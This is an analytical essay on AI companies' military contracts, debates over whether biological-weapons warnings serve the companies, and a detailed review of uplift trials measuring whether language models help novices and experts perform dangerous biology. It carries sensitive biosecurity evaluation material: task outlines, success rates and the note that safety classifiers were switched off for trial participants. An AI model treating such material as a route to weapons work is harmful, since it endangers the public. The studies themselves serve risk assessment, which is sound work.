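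In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to detect objects in drone video. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that about 4,000 employees signed a petition against it and at least 12 resigned. Google let the contract, worth a few million dollars, expire in March 2019. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, and its laboratory DeepMind pledged to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons.

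Google then moved back towards defence in stages. It won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022. In February 2025, citing global competition in AI, it removed the weapons promise from its principles, along with a promise against surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind and co-wrote the announcement, later said that "nothing's changed about our principles", according to the publication Transformer. That is hard to accept, since Google had removed two explicit prohibitions.

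Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. They wanted their companies to keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*), but they did not ask for an end to military work.

In April hundreds of Google employees went further and asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. The first 580 signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Google cannot monitor its models on a network cut off from the internet, so the signatories called refusal "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with harmful uses. This is a strong practical argument, because a company that stays off classified networks avoids the trouble Anthropic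 had enforcing its red lines.

Google signed a classified contract anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that the contract covers "any lawful purpose". It says the models are "not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but experts said that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI thinks that Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. If he is right, that duty could extend to a filter on biological questions.

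Several employees left over the contracts. A Google director resigned in June (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). The research scientist Alex Turner had drafted a framework of red lines and oversight for government contracts, but says nobody at Google evaluated it (Turner, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, resigned in October, objecting to technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). In May, DeepMind staff voted on forming a union and threatened research strikes (Fortune, 2026).

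None of this has influenced Google as the Maven protest did. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs across the industry and Google's closure of many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. By 2026, Google's rivals had also accepted similar terms, and Google had seen how the government treated Anthropic.

In June, Access Now, Amnesty International and more than 200 other organisations and individuals called on companies and states to stop providing AI for the military kill chain (Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*). The demand would rule out targeting but not, for example, help with vaccines for soldiers.

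### The argument of *Mind the Gap*

The protesters say little about biological weapons. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the fear of such weapons has done damage by drawing attention away from what armed forces already do with AI. Sarah Myers West is Khlaaf's colleague at the AI Now Institute, and Meredith Whittaker is at the messaging service Signal.

They start with a 2023 American executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They trace these thresholds largely to fears that a big enough model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They object that computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do. Almost no existing model passed the threshold, so the rules did not cover the models that armed forces were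 already using.

Those forces were using AI for surveillance, intelligence and finding targets. The paper's main example is Israel's use of the systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy in Gaza, which the authors say facilitated a significant civilian death toll. They concede that none of the three was a general-purpose model like ChatGPT, but they treat the systems as a precedent and point to companies that were proposing similar work for general models. The defence contractor Primer, for example, advertised software that would automatically write targeting reports from public sources.

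Developers train commercial models on large amounts of personal data, some of it bought from data brokers, and the same data helps intelligence services identify and follow people. Developers have no reliable way to remove this data from a trained model. Researchers have shown that outsiders can extract training data just by querying a model, even if its parameters are secret. A foreign state could therefore extract personal data from an American model and use it against Americans.

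Commercial models also bring weaknesses into the military systems that use them. A hostile state can plant misleading material on the open web, where developers collect training text, or influence the workers who grade a model's answers. Military engineers normally insist on tracing every component to its origin, which no developer can do for a model trained on the web. The US Navy's chief information officer said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. Khlaaf later noted that the Pentagon had halved its office for operational testing while it hurried to adopt frontier models (AI Now Institute).

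The authors conclude that governments may need to keep commercial models and personal data out of military AI. They also want governments to assess whether armed forces could have their own models, though they expect those to make mistakes too. A developer could accept all this and still build a separate model for the army. The argument is strongest against developers' current practice of adapting a general commercial product. It applies to every supplier, so the Pentagon did not solve the problem by replacing Claude with ChatGPT and Grok.

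### Errors in targeting

The paper's weak point in 2024 was its reliance on older kinds of AI. Since then, the reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran has made the concern about general models much less hypothetical. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf described an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model took a word like "payment" to mean a payload, which put people on a target list. Somebody caught that mistake, but Khlaaf doubts that operators under time pressure will always check.

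The interview was about a project of the same name by AI Now and Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. Khlaaf explained that armed forces link several AI systems in a chain, and each passes its errors to the next. If each of four systems in a chain were right 90% of the time and nobody corrected their mistakes, the whole chain would be right only about 66% of the time. She put the accuracy of such systems at 30 to 60%, but did not say in the interview which tasks she meant.

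Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Khlaaf replies that people tend to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. It may also be impossible to find out afterwards whether AI was used in a strike. The US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The company that supplied the AI would not know either.

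These cases show that the errors happen and that it is hard to establish who is responsible for them. They do not show whether AI-assisted targeting kills more civilians than targeting without it, because people also make terrible mistakes when they choose targets without AI. Opponents can fairly reply that the armed forces adopting the technology should have to provide that comparison.

### Present and future harms

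A developer can take the harms of military AI seriously and still worry about biological weapons. An army may misuse AI in targeting while somebody else misuses it in a laboratory, and a government can regulate both. Anthropic has warned about biological weapons as insistently as any company, and it also started a public argument about surveillance and autonomous weapons. That counts against the claim that concern about biological weapons draws attention away from military harms. But neither of Anthropic's red lines covered AI that proposes targets for a person to approve, which is close to the use that worried Khlaaf and colleagues.

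How much attention biology deserves depends on uplift, meaning how much AI models raise the risk of a man-made outbreak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such an outbreak killing a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, or an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If AI models raised that chance by 50%, they would add an average of 500 deaths a year, and biology would deserve a great deal of attention. If they raised it by 1%, they would add 10, and critics could reasonably say that officials had their priorities wrong.

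### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Critics also say that developers talk about catastrophe because it is profitable. Alexander (2026) describes three versions of this charge in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* and rejects them all. The first is that warning about a product's dangers makes it sound powerful. The second is that talk of extinction takes up news coverage that might otherwise go to present harms. The third is that if governments decide only a few big companies can be trusted with AI, those companies will lose their competitors, which is a form of regulatory capture.

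Small (2026) reported in April, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public, that President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of regulatory capture. Khlaaf has called Anthropic's reputation for safety a "veneer" that it used to market itself (AI Now Institute). The pseudonymous blogger Cremieux argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that the company makes strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence, and that governments may respond with rules that hold back useful science.

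Amodei himself has said that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about risks when so much money and power is at stake, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Those stakes would normally lead a company to understate risks, but the critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating them.

Anthropic's behaviour fits the charge only in part. It spends money on running its safety classifiers and gives up some customers by keeping its protein-design abilities from general users. The legal duties that Anthropic (2026) proposed in June have revenue and spending thresholds, so they would apply to very large developers, presumably including Anthropic. Small start-ups would be exempt, which weakens the idea that the proposal is meant to keep newcomers out. However, a large company that releases open-weight models might find the duties harder to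 meet than Anthropic would, because it cannot monitor its users.

A warning may be true even if the person giving it stands to profit from it. Alexander adds that the leaders of AI companies gave these warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. That figure is for AI in general, so it is only weak evidence about biological weapons.

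Better evidence on biology comes from a meeting in April, when more than 100 experts gathered at Asilomar in California to discuss how AI may affect nuclear and biological weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The meeting shows that concern extends beyond the companies, but not how great the danger is. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asked whether the recent alarm was hype before a stock market listing or a distraction from other problems, and guessed that the truth was "somewhere in the middle" (Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026)). Jetelina accepts that AI speeds up biological knowledge but expects physical laboratory work to remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

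Khlaaf also dismissed Anthropic's filter on nuclear weapons as security theatre, because a model that was not trained on nuclear secrets cannot reveal them (AI Now Institute). This criticism applies poorly to biology, where researchers publish much of the relevant science.

Whether the biological warnings are true depends entirely on uplift, not on a company's motives, but those motives do affect how far anyone should rely on the company's own evidence. Anthropic reported in September that it had blocked research that might have contributed to biological weapons. Volz noted that it did not name the researchers or their institutions. Outsiders therefore cannot check its judgement of them.

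### Independence

If the public has to rely on developers for much of this evidence, it matters who their customers are. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, contrast AI with nuclear engineering, where elected representatives, regulators and experts first settled how much risk was acceptable, and engineers then had to show that each system met the standard. The strictest industrial safety level they cite allows a system to fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed. AI developers write their own standards, using words like "catastrophe" without figures.

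Khlaaf and West argue that selling AI models to the military makes outside scrutiny harder. The company keeps its development work secret and the armed forces classify how they use the model, so nobody outside can examine either.

Critics' demand for figures is easier to meet for targeting than for biology. Engineers can count how often a system mistakes a bus for a lorry, but they have no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks to calculate a rate from. The critics' objection to who sets the standard applies fully to biology, because each developer chooses its own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it promises stronger safeguards.

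A military contract can also make a company reluctant to publish bad news about its model, especially now that the government has punished one supplier for disagreeing with it. Employees may not disclose such news either. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she is not allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher who left DeepMind in October, said that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deploys its AI. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under a consistent process and protects staff who raise concerns.

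Foreign governments might discount a warning about biological weapons if it came from a company that supplies the American armed forces. That could matter if Amodei is right that even dictatorships have reason to cooperate against bioterrorism.

Refusing military work would remove only some of this pressure, because investors and commercial customers want good news too. Anthropic held a Pentagon contract when it defied Hegseth, so the contract did not keep the company silent. A developer that avoided government altogether would also lose access to classified intelligence and to tests that only a government can authorise. This loss would be serious if models give substantial uplift, and smaller if they give very little. But a developer can cooperate on such tests without supplying combat units, and it can let testers with no stake in the contract publish their findings.

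### Who does the work instead

Palantir took over Maven when Google left, and the Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system. Other suppliers took over Anthropic's classified work. People who favour staying involved conclude that when a careful developer refuses, a less careful one gets the job. Emil Michael said in September that the Pentagon needs to use software "in an unconstrained way" (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), which favours suppliers with the fewest limits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

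Opponents can answer that this reasoning would excuse almost any work that someone else was willing to do. The Maven protest kept Google out of that programme and made the company wary of defence projects afterwards, although Maven itself continued. Employees of Google and OpenAI tried to get their companies to refuse together with a joint letter in February.

When a company refuses surveillance or targeting work, the effect depends on whether the next supplier has a less reliable model or looser terms, not on uplift. In biology, uplift matters a great deal. A careless supplier to a classified biodefence laboratory is dangerous if its model enables trained scientists to do harmful work they could not otherwise do, and much less dangerous if it only saves them time.

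## Do models help people without training to do dangerous biology?

Researchers have tested novices more thoroughly than scientists or weapons specialists because novices are easier to recruit. Novices with a model answer hard biology questions far better than novices with a search engine. But in the largest laboratory trial, about the same small share of each group finished the work.

The earliest controlled exercises tested only planning and involved no laboratory work. In January 2024 RAND reported that teams planning an imaginary biological attack did not do significantly better with a language model than with the internet alone. That month OpenAI published a test of GPT-4 with 50 scientists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use the model, which raised the scientists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but chance could explain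 both gains. The models used in these exercises are now several generations old.

### A pilot with ten volunteers

Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five, picked at random, could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while the other five had only the internet. Each volunteer had about three days to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein related to insulin, and anyone who failed could try once more.

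Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempts, four people with ChatGPT had finished, compared with three without it. A final test detected the protein in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other group.

With groups this small, chance could easily produce these gaps. If ChatGPT made no difference and four of the ten volunteers would have finished on their first attempt anyway, a random split would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. A lead at least as large as the one after the second attempts would occur half the time.

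An expert also helped volunteers who got stuck, for example by helping them word another question to the model, so the pilot does not show what either group could have done alone. The task was so easy that most of the internet group eventually finished it, which left little room for a model to improve on their results.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should give up on statistical significance and instead record in detail how people work with a model and where they go wrong. That is the best use of ten volunteers, but a government cannot use the results to estimate how large the uplift is.

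### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of practice in the main laboratory techniques, but half came from biological subjects. About four in five were undergraduates.

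An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everybody first had four hours of training in how to use models. The model group could choose among the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four people in that group later admitted to using them occasionally, but leaving those four out did not change any conclusion.

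Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together approximate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Staff gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The list of available materials included some that were useless for the tasks. The assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

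Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main measure, how many people completed all three core tasks, so that they could not choose one after seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, helped pay for the work and had a seat on the advisory board, but had no authority over the trial's design.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
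|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The same few people tended to succeed at several tasks. If success at each core task were unrelated to success at the others, about 2% of the model group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three, given the rates in the table. The real figures were several times higher, partly because participants had to pass the cell task before they could attempt the virus task, and probably also because some people were more able or persistent than the rest. A determined attacker may be more like them than like the average volunteer.

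### What nine completions can show

In the model group, 4 of 77 people finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. If two more people in the model group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, the higher of the two. Active Site warns that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a ratio of 0.79, which taken literally means that models made novices about a fifth less likely to finish. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio.

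The trial's results are therefore consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it. They are hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase. In percentage points, the same counts are consistent with anything from a drop of about 10 points to a gain of about 7.

Experts had expected models to help more, and the trial counts against their forecast as a gain in percentage points but not as a ratio. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people before the results came out, including virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. The trial makes that 15-point gain very unlikely, but the forecast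 ratio of 2.25 lies inside the interval. The prediction that a quarter of novices with a model would succeed was wrong, but models may still roughly double a small chance of success.

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. They overestimated what novices could do even without a model, which is surprising because virologists know how hard the work is.

Hong and colleagues had also expected more people to finish, planning for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had.

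### Progress short of completion

More people passed the earlier stages, so comparisons there are more informative. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of DNA assembly. These 21 results are not independent, because somebody who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead.

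The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive. In the model group, 53 of 77 people succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. If models made no difference, the model group would have a lead at least this large in the number of successes about 6% of the time by chance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded in the model group and 40 of 64 in the internet group, and the corresponding figure was 2.5%. These results are suggestive but not conclusive. Both percentages count only gaps in the models' favour, and would roughly double if the test counted gaps in either direction. The researchers also compared several tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap this large by chance.

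After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that AI models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, they estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio from the nine completions was 0.79. The estimate is higher because it also draws on the other tasks, so it depends on the assumption that an AI model's help with one task is a guide to its help with another.

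Hong and colleagues argue that partial progress matters because people who get further may eventually finish. That is plausible for someone with more than eight weeks, but the trial did not follow anyone for longer than that.

### Larger gains at a computer

Models made a much bigger difference when novices only had to answer questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study run for Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological security. The study used eight sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to long problems that required programming.

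Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on the shorter questions over two months. They alternated between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's performance with and without models. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with models or without. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

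The odds of a right answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Even 2.63 would be a large effect. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, somewhat more than three times as many right answers. Novices with models still got more than four answers in five wrong, partly because many questions asked for every true statement in a list and a nearly right answer scored nothing.

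On a test of practical problems in virology, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, while experts using only the internet scored 22%. On a test about human pathogens, novices with models scored 41% and the experts 31%. The experts scored higher in molecular biology, by 33% to 25%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time, so these results probably overstate how well the novices did relative to the experts.

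Models did not help with one long virology problem, on which people with them scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source. This evidence is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

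The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In molecular biology, the models scored 49% without human help, about twice the score of the novices who used them. Assisted novices clearly beat the models only on a general exam of very hard questions, and some participants had found those questions online.

The study's main weakness is that ten people answered all the shorter questions. Some participants also had experience testing models or writing prompts, which most novices lack. About 90% of those with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards, but some may have met refusals without mentioning them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models may be lowering the barrier of specialised expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support the claim about expertise but provide no evidence about tacit knowledge, because nobody in the study had to do anything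 by hand.

Developers run similar trials themselves. Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, Anthropic had novices work on plans for acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues say these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic said in March 2025 that even the best plan from one of its trials contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. Meta has said it ran a novice trial too, but it gave no figures.

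### Why the laboratory results were weaker

Participants in both of the larger studies used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The difference between the laboratory results and the computer-based results must therefore come from the tasks, the participants or the time they had.

Tacit knowledge is the usual answer, and there is some evidence for it. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with access to models ranked it above any single model. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may be better than written answers for teaching sterile technique or how to judge whether cells look healthy.

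But the results for individual tasks do not fit this explanation. The researchers had expected keeping cells alive to be hard, because people usually learn it from a teacher. More than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task where models seemed to help most. Models helped least with assembling DNA, which depends heavily on analysis at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer an explanation for the DNA result in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they went back to the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it seemed that most of them knew what to do but could not do it.

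According to the notebooks, many participants had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The models had often given wrong advice. In the participants' last attempts, only 33 used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Dividing the 12 successes by those 29 people gives a success rate of 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

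This suggests that the novices failed partly because of the models' answers, not only because of their own lab skills. Poor answers don't explain every failure, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. Those 29 may also have been more careful or more skilled than the others, in which case correct advice would have helped the rest less than the 41% success rate suggests.

Many novices also made limited use of what the models offered. In the laboratory trial, people in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. However, those who used models more heavily were no more likely to keep their cells alive. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

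In the computer study, by contrast, novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The two findings are compatible. Deferring to a model helps when it is right more often than the user, as it was on most of the computer tasks. But when the model picks the wrong materials, a novice who defers to it can lose weeks, because they may not discover the mistake until an experiment fails.

A failed experiment with living cells can set someone back days, compared with minutes for an error on a computer task. The laboratory trial gave each person at most 156 hours, whereas somebody with a year could repeat failed steps many times. That person would also have to find the materials, equip a laboratory and avoid attention, all of which the researchers took care of or left out. Active Site points out that the virus in the trial was also simpler to make than influenza. Some of these differences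 make the trial harder than a real attempt, and others make it easier. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says it is not yet known whether the trial was harder or easier overall.

### How much of a barrier inexperience is

Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their SecureBio colleagues argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people put too much faith in inexperience as a defence. They object to using the single label “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to recognise common failures in weeks or months, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They note that about 7,500 students, some still at school, take part each year in an international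 competition to engineer biological systems.

The laboratory trial supports the claim about manual techniques. Without help from AI, 78% of the internet group learned to measure small volumes accurately, and five people completed all three core tasks. Far fewer succeeded when they had to combine several techniques, with only 12% of the same group producing the virus. The students in the competition are weaker evidence, because most presumably have teachers and team-mates to correct their mistakes.

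Jia and colleagues also argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, a model could be dangerous without supplying expert judgement. The trial cannot settle this, because it used a harmless stand-in and did not test whether participants could acquire the materials.

### From the models of 2025 to those of 2026

All of these results come from models released before the autumn of 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues compared those models with models from 2026 and found that the newer ones no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts. The newer models also coped much better with badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. This is good evidence that the advice has improved, but no novice has acted on the better advice in a laboratory.

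The recount of the notebooks allows a rough estimate of how much difference better advice might make. Suppose a newer model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12, or 32% of the model group instead of 16%. If the number of people completing all three core tasks had also roughly doubled, from 4 to 8, about 10% of the group would have finished.

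That estimate may be too high if the people who followed bad advice were also less skilled at lab work. It may be too low if newer models also help with the practical steps, or help the 17 people who never requested materials. Either way, a trial of the same size probably could not distinguish 8 completions out of 77 from 5 out of 76.

Recent tests of the models alone suggest that they are strong but still unreliable in everyday laboratory work. Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBench-Protocol*, asked nine models to adapt published laboratory procedures in ways that scientists had needed in real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. In November, OpenAI introduced a set of 100 tasks on raw experimental results, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle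 everyday wet-lab science*. OpenAI points out that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are common in everyday lab work. A novice working alone would often encounter both.

Higher scores on older tests are less informative than they used to be. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks. Progress is also uneven between releases. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest flagship as highly capable in biology but not distinctly better than its predecessors.

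This evidence makes it likely that a novice would get more help from a model in late 2026 than the participants did in 2025. How much more is uncertain, because nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues leave the question to future studies.

After seeing the results, the forecasters expected little change if the trial were repeated. Their median prediction was that 7% of a model group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They had not seen the recount of the notebooks, and Parry and colleagues acknowledge that scores on digital tests have tended to exceed most forecasts.

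Repeating the trial would be affordable. It cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology questions, according to the METR article. The article describes the need for skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money, since four people had to work on the project for more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial, and they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The article therefore proposes running such trials about every six months, separately from individual releases, and using them to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do.

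Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a stronger trial result would change the risk of a real outbreak. The median estimate was a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Among those who answered again after the trial, it fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, the median estimate would be 0.7%. These figures are judgements, and the middle half of the original answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. On the median estimates, even a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only about double the overall risk, presumably because an attacker would still face the obstacles that no laboratory trial includes.

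## Do models help trained scientists and state programmes?

Trained scientists have the laboratory skills that the novices in Active Site's trial lacked, so they can do more with a model's advice, although they may need it less. Nobody appears to have run a comparable laboratory trial with scientists, and no outsider can run one inside a state weapons programme. Most of the evidence therefore comes from written tests, assessments of specialised design software and a few records of what scientists have asked a model to do.

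### Novices or experts

People with scientific training were behind some of the best-known biological attacks and attempts. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had earlier put people with graduate degrees to work on biological weapons. The FBI concluded that a senior scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial.

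These cases also show why it is hard to judge how much a model would help an expert. Aum's biological weapons failed, so its scientists might have benefited from help correcting their mistakes. If the FBI was right, the army scientist succeeded without such help.

Another reason to worry about experts is that they will probably benefit from a model's new abilities before novices do, because they are better at judging its answers. A molecular biologist would probably have caught the wrong advice that misled many novices in Active Site's trial. If experts benefit first, a developer that waits for proof that a model helps novices before strengthening its safeguards will act too late to stop it from helping experts.

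The reply is that experts need the least help. An expert who already succeeds 60% of the time can improve by at most two thirds, whereas a novice with a 1% chance of success could improve tenfold. There are also far more novices. In an invented example, a country has 100 million untrained adults and 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million in each group tries to cause an outbreak. That makes an average of 100 novices and 0.1 biologists. If a novice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and a biologist has a 1 in 100 chance, each group produces an average of 0.001 successful attacks. A model would therefore add the same risk by doubling either group's chance of success.

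Nobody knows the real figures, and the calculation leaves out two reasons to worry about experts. It treats attackers as individuals, but a state can hire hundreds of biologists and doesn't need to find one who already wants to cause an outbreak. It also assumes that the expert is attempting something experts can already do. If nobody can do it yet, the expert also starts with almost no chance, and a model could make a very large difference.

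National security specialists do not seem to have singled out one group as the main concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy percent thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. They saw the chief threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. A state with money and laboratories but few specialists falls between the novice and the expert, and might gain more from a model than either.

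### Tests against specialists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio uses, consists of difficult questions about problems in virology laboratories. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original 2025 study answered 43.8% of them correctly. Virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own areas of expertise.

The gap between models and experts has since widened. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in late 2026, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did equally well on an updated version of the test that makes shortcuts harder. But it scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and it did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio excluded questions the model refused to answer, so these scores measure the model's knowledge, not the help a member of the public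 would get.

Virologists scored 22% on questions that are deliberately hard. In their own laboratories, they can usually consult colleagues, repeat an experiment or think about a problem for a week, so the score does not show how often they fail to solve problems there.

The comparison also does not measure uplift, because it compares a model with a scientist, not scientists with and without a model. Suppose a virologist who would get 22% of the answers right works with a model that gets 61% right. If the virologist always recognised a correct answer, the pair would score between 61% and 83%, depending on how many questions both would have got right separately. If the virologist could not tell right answers from wrong ones, they might replace some of their own correct answers with the model's mistakes. Specialists should lose fewer of a model's correct answers than the novices studied by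 Zhang and colleagues did, but the test does not measure how many fewer.

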